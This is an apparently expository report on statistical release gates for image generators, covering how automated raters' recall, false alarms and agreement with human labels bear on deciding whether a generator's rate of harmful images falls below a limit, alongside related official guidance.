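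If releasing a harmful generator is 19 times as bad as blocking an acceptable one, the developer should release a generator only when the probability that it is harmful is below 5%. If it is three times as bad, the threshold is 25%. The usual demand for 95% confidence roughly matches the first case, although 95% confidence doesn't strictly mean a 5% probability that the generator is harmful.

Few developers could measure the harm from wrongly releasing a generator or wrongly blocking one, but they can ask whether they could undo the mistake. Wrongly blocking a generator usually leads to some delay and another round of tests. If a company wrongly releases a generator that runs on its own servers, it can tighten the monitor or withdraw the model. Once a company publishes a model for download, anyone can keep a copy, so the company can't fully withdraw it. An open model should therefore have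 to meet a stricter standard than a hosted one.

### A gate with a 1% limit

Suppose a generator produces 3,000 images from hostile prompts and the rater flags 15 of them, or 0.5%. The developer has tested the rater on 100 images that people judged harmful. The generator passes if a cautious upper estimate of the share of harmful images is below 1%.

The estimate allows for two kinds of uncertainty. Fifteen flags could be low by chance, so the developer uses the upper end of a 95% interval for the flagged share, which is 0.82%. The rater also misses some harmful images, and its exact recall is uncertain, so the developer divides 0.82% by the lower end of a 95% interval for recall.

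| Known harmful images caught | Lower end for recall | Upper estimate of the harmful rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 of 100 | 82.4% | just under 1% | Pass |
| 70 of 100 | 60.0% | about 1.4% | Fail |

These are exact (Clopper-Pearson) two-sided intervals. Each of the two ends has at most a 2.5% chance of being wrong in the dangerous direction, so the final estimate is too low at most 5% of the time. The calculation treats all 15 flagged images as harmful, so false alarms can make the generator look worse than it is, but not better.

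The best estimate of the harmful rate for the generator in the second row is 0.5% / 0.7, or about 0.7%, which is under the limit. The generator fails because the rater was tested on too few images to rule out a rate above the limit, and more images could change the result. If the same rater caught 700 of 1,000 known harmful images and flagged 50 of 10,000 new ones, the upper estimate would be 0.98% and the generator would pass.

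The fewer images the rater flags, the less reliable it has to be:

| Flags in 3,000 images | Upper end for the flagged share | Catches needed out of 100 known harmful images |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12% | 20 |
| 3 | 0.29% | 39 |
| 10 | 0.61% | 72 |
| 15 | 0.82% | 90 |
| 20 | 1.03% | No recall is high enough |

Relying on the first row would be risky. A rater that catches only 20 in 100 harmful images may catch one kind of harm, such as gore, and miss everything else. If the new generator's harmful images are of another kind, recall on them could be close to zero. The known harmful images therefore have to resemble the ones the generator would produce.

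### What false alarms do to the gate

Making no allowance for false alarms protects the public but can wrongly block a safe generator. The next table shows how often a generator would pass if the rater's true recall is 90% and the gate allows up to 15 flags.

| True harmful rate | No false alarms | 1 false alarm per 1,000 harmless images | 5 per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | nearly 100% | 57% |
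| 0.25% | nearly 100% | 96% | 9% |
| 0.5% | 72% | 42% | under 1% |
| 1% | about 1% | under 1% | under 1% |

With a specificity of 99.5%, the gate would block a completely harmless generator 43% of the time. Even with no false alarms, it would block more than a quarter of generators whose harmful rate is half the limit. To pass reliably, a developer has to aim for a harmful rate of about a quarter of the limit.

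Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, propose a test that accounts for false alarms. Let L be the limit, R the rater's recall and F its false alarm rate, which is 1 minus specificity. The rater would flag a share a = RL + F(1 − L) of the images from a generator exactly at the limit. A generator passes only if its flagged share is below

$$c = a - 1.645\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n} + L^2\,\frac{R(1-R)}{m_1} + (1-L)^2\,\frac{F(1-F)}{m_0}}$$

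Here n is the number of images the model rates, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of known harmful and harmless images used to estimate R and F. The value 1.645 sets the risk of wrongly passing a generator at 5%.

Suppose the developer tests the rater on 100 harmful and 2,000 harmless images and finds no false alarms. The release test then allows up to 18 flags if the rater's recall is 90% and up to 13 if it is 70%, so a generator with 15 flags still passes in the first case and fails in the second, as before. If the rater wrongly flagged ten of the 2,000 harmless images and its recall was 90%, the release test would allow up to 28 flags, and a harmless generator would nearly always pass.

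The formula is less dependable near a 1% limit than at higher ones. If a rater makes no false alarms on 2,000 images, the formula sets its false alarm rate to exactly zero. The main illustration in *Noisy but Valid* uses a limit of 25%, and the experiments use text. Feng and colleagues also find that a judge improves on human labels alone only if it is accurate enough, and that having to estimate its error rates considerably reduces statistical power.

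A simpler remedy is to have people check the flagged images, which takes minutes when there are only 15. If they rejected six as false alarms, the remaining nine would give an upper estimate of about 0.95%, and the generator would pass even with the rater that caught 70 of 100. The developer would still need the recall test, because checking flagged images doesn't show how many harmful ones the rater missed.

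### Fixed agreement cut-offs

The best-known cut-offs come from Klaus Krippendorff, who developed alpha. Researchers following them draw firm conclusions only from ratings with an alpha of at least 0.80, and tentative ones down to 0.67. A fixed number is easy to check and hard to renegotiate just before a launch. But these cut-offs can approve the wrong rater, as an example with 1% harmful images shows:

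| Rater | Recall | Harmless images flagged | Alpha against the reference labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 0% | 0.82 |
| B | 95% | 1% | 0.64 |

Rater B is usually the better choice for a release gate, even though its alpha is below the lower cut-off and rater A's is above the higher one. Rater B misses one in 20 harmful images, compared with six in 20 for rater A, and people would have to discard only about 30 false alarms in a test of 3,000 images. Alpha counts a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, but a person can easily correct a false alarm and never sees a miss.

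The cut-offs are more useful for checking the human labels. In the study by Giakoumoglou and colleagues, agreement between people was 0.80 to 0.85 on violence, sexual content and self-harm, but just over 0.60 on hate and stereotypes. Those figures are kappas, but a cut-off of 0.67 would clearly separate the two groups of categories. A recall of 90% on hate means less if people disagree about which images are hateful.

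### Matching a human rater

Another possible standard is that the model should do as well as the person it replaces. The test by Calderon and colleagues requires a model to win against at least half of the human raters, but they note that high-stakes uses could require more.

Many models fail this kind of test. Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With a standard prompt, models passed in 35% of 201 model-dataset combinations. With each model's best prompting technique, the pass rate rose to 47%, but this gave each model up to five attempts on the same items. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of the 20 datasets and GPT-5.6 Terra on eight of 17.

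Whether a model passed depended more on the task than on the model. Every model failed on one set of image captions, where people agreed very well (0.87). Omar and colleagues could check the test itself on CIFAR-10H, a set of small photographs with known correct labels. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. This is good evidence that the test works on images with a correct answer, but weaker evidence that it works for harm, where the correct answer is often in dispute.

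Matching human accuracy is also the wrong target for some release gates. If trained people catch 70% of a subtle kind of harm, a model that matches them would still fail the generator in the worked example. A model that does worse than people can be good enough if the measured rate of harmful images is far below the limit. Developers can compare a model with people to decide whether to replace a person with it, but the comparison doesn't establish whether either one is reliable enough to decide a release.

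### Lessons from automated essay scoring

Testing organisations faced this question when computers began to score essays in high-stakes exams. Williamson et al. set out guidelines for using automated scores alongside human ones in such exams. The guidelines cover agreement with human scores, but also whether the system suits the purpose of the test, whether its scores generalise across tasks, and how they affect subgroups of test-takers.

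Researchers in this field commonly report the weighted kappa between machine and human raters, and how far it falls below the weighted kappa between two humans. They also compare the average machine and human scores. Both comparisons would improve a release gate. The first accounts for how hard the task is for people, and the second detects a rater that is consistently too lenient, even if it agrees with people on most items.

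Suppose a model's image ratings could decide a release only if its kappa was no more than 0.10 below that of human raters. None of the three moderation tools tested by Giakoumoglou and colleagues would then qualify for any type of harm. OpenAI's service came closest, on violence, with a kappa of 0.71 compared with 0.85 among people.

Essays are grouped by who wrote them, whereas generated images would be grouped by features including who is pictured and the style of the image. An overall figure isn't enough because performance can differ between subgroups. OpenAI's classifier for child sexual abuse images, for example, has much lower recall on images tagged as Black.

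The analogy with essay scoring is limited because every essay gets a score, so an exam board soon has thousands of useful comparisons, while a test of 3,000 images may contain only 30 harmful ones. Exam boards can also keep people in the process. Texas uses both machine and human scoring for its state tests, and the Texas Education Agency discusses hand-scoring, agreement and the machine's confidence in its scores.

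### Minimum recall in each category

A minimum recall for each type of harm suits a release decision better than an agreement score does, because it limits how often the rater misses harmful images, the error that lets a harmful generator pass. It also stops good results on gore from hiding poor results on self-harm. Its main drawback is that measuring recall for each type requires many harmful images.

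A rater must catch all 29 of 29 harmful images to show, with 95% confidence, that its recall is above 90%. A rater whose recall was exactly 90% would do this slightly less than 5% of the time (0.9²⁹). The test needs 46 images if one miss is allowed and 61 if two are. Showing recall above 95% at the same confidence takes 59 images with no misses.

A rater can pass with a test of as few as 29 harmful images, but a larger test is better. A rater with a true recall of 95% would catch all 29 only 23% of the time, so the developer would usually reject it. Giving such a rater an 80% chance of passing takes roughly 200 harmful images per category. People would have to find and label all of them, and some categories may not have that many suitable images.

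Measuring the generator's rate of unsafe pictures also takes a large sample. OpenAI's rate of zero for extremism with Images 2.5 could come from as few as 39 prompts. If so, the true rate could be as high as 7.4%, using a one-sided 95% bound and assuming that the grader never misses an unsafe picture. A developer would need 299 prompts without an unsafe picture to support a rate below 1%.

The same problem affects the other categories. Sunburst, one of the two new models, had measured rates above 1% in four of the nine categories. The other five rates were below 1%, but their upper bounds were all above it, assuming the smallest prompt counts that fit the published percentages. For example, the 0.36% rate for hate fits one picture in about 277, which gives an upper bound of 1.7%. Sunburst would therefore have failed a 1% gate in every category even with a perfect grader, more because the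 test was small than because the model was unsafe.

Separate gates also make it harder for a safe generator to pass. If it has a 90% chance of passing each of nine independent gates, it has a 39% chance of passing them all. A developer can raise that chance with larger samples, or keep strict gates for the most serious harms and treat failures on the others as warnings that people must review.

### Official guidance

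Official guidance describes how to check an automated grader but doesn't set a pass mark for one.

In the European Union, the main document is the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI), published in 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code as voluntary. According to the European Commission, the chapter is relevant only to the small number of companies that provide the most advanced models, which probably excludes many image generators.

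Companies that sign the code promise that their model evaluations will have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. They can show internal validity by using large enough samples, measuring statistical power, repeating runs under different conditions, and reporting agreement between human annotators. When a company argues that a new model is as safe as an older one, it must leave a safety margin wide enough to cover measurement errors. These requirements are sensible, and the worked gate meets several of them. But the appendix on evaluations sets no minimum recall or agreement for a grader, and companies write their own criteria for acceptable risk.

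The code's four specified risks are weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent appear only among the examples that companies should draw on when they look for further risks.

In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published draft guidance on automated tests of language models, which it describes in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* as preliminary and voluntary. Smith (2026) reports in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* that NIST considers automated tests most useful for structured, verifiable tasks and less useful for subjective ones. The draft also advises evaluators to publish confidence intervals and avoid overgeneralising. Rating nudity under a precise rule is close to a structured, verifiable task,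 while rating stereotypes is more subjective.

Civil rights groups wanted NIST to go further. In *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), the National Fair Housing Alliance and 17 other organisations asked for results by protected group and for documented human oversight in high-stakes uses. The Alliance had tested chatbots that recommend homes, and its manual checks found invented answers and faulty prompts that the automated scoring had missed. It also warned that the test would break if a company withdrew the judge model.

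The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, gives the most specific advice about graders. Its *Best Practice* (2026) recommends that evaluators compare a model grader's judgments with human ones on a representative sample, check the grader for bias, keep logs of its answers, and use the same grader for every model they compare. For risk assessment, it suggests worst-case statistics instead of averages.

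For a release gate, a developer needs a set of harmful images in addition to a representative sample, because the representative sample would contain too few harmful images to measure recall. The Network's guidance mostly concerns what language models can do, and it leaves out tests of safeguards like those OpenAI ran on its image generators.

### What should a gate do when people disagree?

The harmful rate can depend almost entirely on how many raters must call an image unsafe before it counts as harmful. Among DIVE's contested images, the rate is 5.5% if all five policy raters must agree, 24% if three must, and 63% if one is enough. For the larger pool that these images came from, the figures are 44%, 53% and 66%. However good the rating model is, the developer still has to choose which figure to compare with the limit.

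One option is to report the distribution of people's ratings. A release gate could require that at most 1% of images be ones that most people consider harmful, and at most 3% be ones that a quarter of people do. This keeps minority objections visible without letting one person block a release. The model must then predict how people's ratings divide, which is harder than predicting the majority's verdict. Omar and colleagues offer a stricter version of their test in which a model also fails if it makes the ratings much more consistent than people's, because this would hide real disagreement. They leave a full test of the model's distribution of answers to future research.

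A developer can instead name the people whose judgment counts. Trained analysts should decide whether an image is illegal, and policy raters whether it breaks a company's rule. For stereotypes, there is a strong case for counting the judgment of the people depicted. A developer can then require the model to match each named group separately, but Omar and colleagues' version of this needs at least three ratings per image from every group, or 15 per image with DIVE's five ethnic groups. Members of a named group may also disagree with each other. In DIVE, people from the same group disagreed almost as much as people in general.

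The third option is to require human review when the disagreement could change the result. The developer counts flags twice, once under a strict reading of the policy and once under a lenient one. If the gate allows 15 flags, a generator with eight flags under the lenient reading and 12 under the strict one passes, while a generator with 20 and 40 fails. If a generator has eight and 40, a panel of people reviews the 32 disputed images.

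This is the most practical of the three, because it uses people's time only where their answer matters. But a panel that meets a few days before a launch will be under pressure to approve it. The developer should therefore choose the panel, the voting rule and the limit before anyone sees the results. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science describes a similar practice, preregistration, in which researchers agree on their methods before they collect data.

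### Should a model make the decision at all?

The volume of images is a strong reason to automate a live monitor but a weaker one to automate a release decision. Having three people rate each of 3,000 images, at 40 seconds per rating, would take 100 hours, which 13 people could finish in a working day. A large company can afford that for a major release.

Automation helps more before that point. A developer may want to test 50 versions of a generator during training, which would take people 5,000 hours. A model that needs six seconds per image can rate 3,000 images in five hours, or in much less time if it rates many at once. RAND, a US research organisation, found that a simple automated grader matched or beat non-experts on several text tasks, using less than a thousandth of the time and money.

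A model also applies the same standard to the first image and the last because, as Calderon and colleagues point out, it doesn't get tired. This makes comparisons between versions fairer, as long as the developer keeps the rating model fixed. Automated rating spares people a good deal of distressing work. In OpenAI's April test, a full human review would have meant looking at hundreds of violating pictures. With an automated gate, people still have to see the known harmful images and some of the flagged ones, but they can reuse the known images in later tests if the rater's error rates stay stable.

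The most serious objection is that developers will train their generators to satisfy the gate. NFHA's letter notes that tests often become targets for optimisation. If a developer uses the same rater to filter training images and to decide the release, the harmful pictures that remain will mostly be ones the rater can't recognise. The recall the developer measured earlier then no longer applies, and the gate becomes easier to pass without a matching improvement in the generator's safety. Using a different rater for the gate reduces this risk, though different models often make the same mistakes.

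The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that evaluators who automate grading may drift towards measuring whatever a machine can score easily. For images, that would mean precise limits on visible nudity and blood, and little attention to stereotypes or misleading documents.

These objections apply more to letting a model approve a release than to letting it block one. People can quickly check the images a rater flags, but the developer learns little from a low number of flags until someone has measured what the rater misses. A rater of fairly modest reliability can therefore be used to block a release automatically, pending human review. Using it to approve a release without further checks requires recent evidence of its recall for each serious harm, measured on images from the generator being judged.
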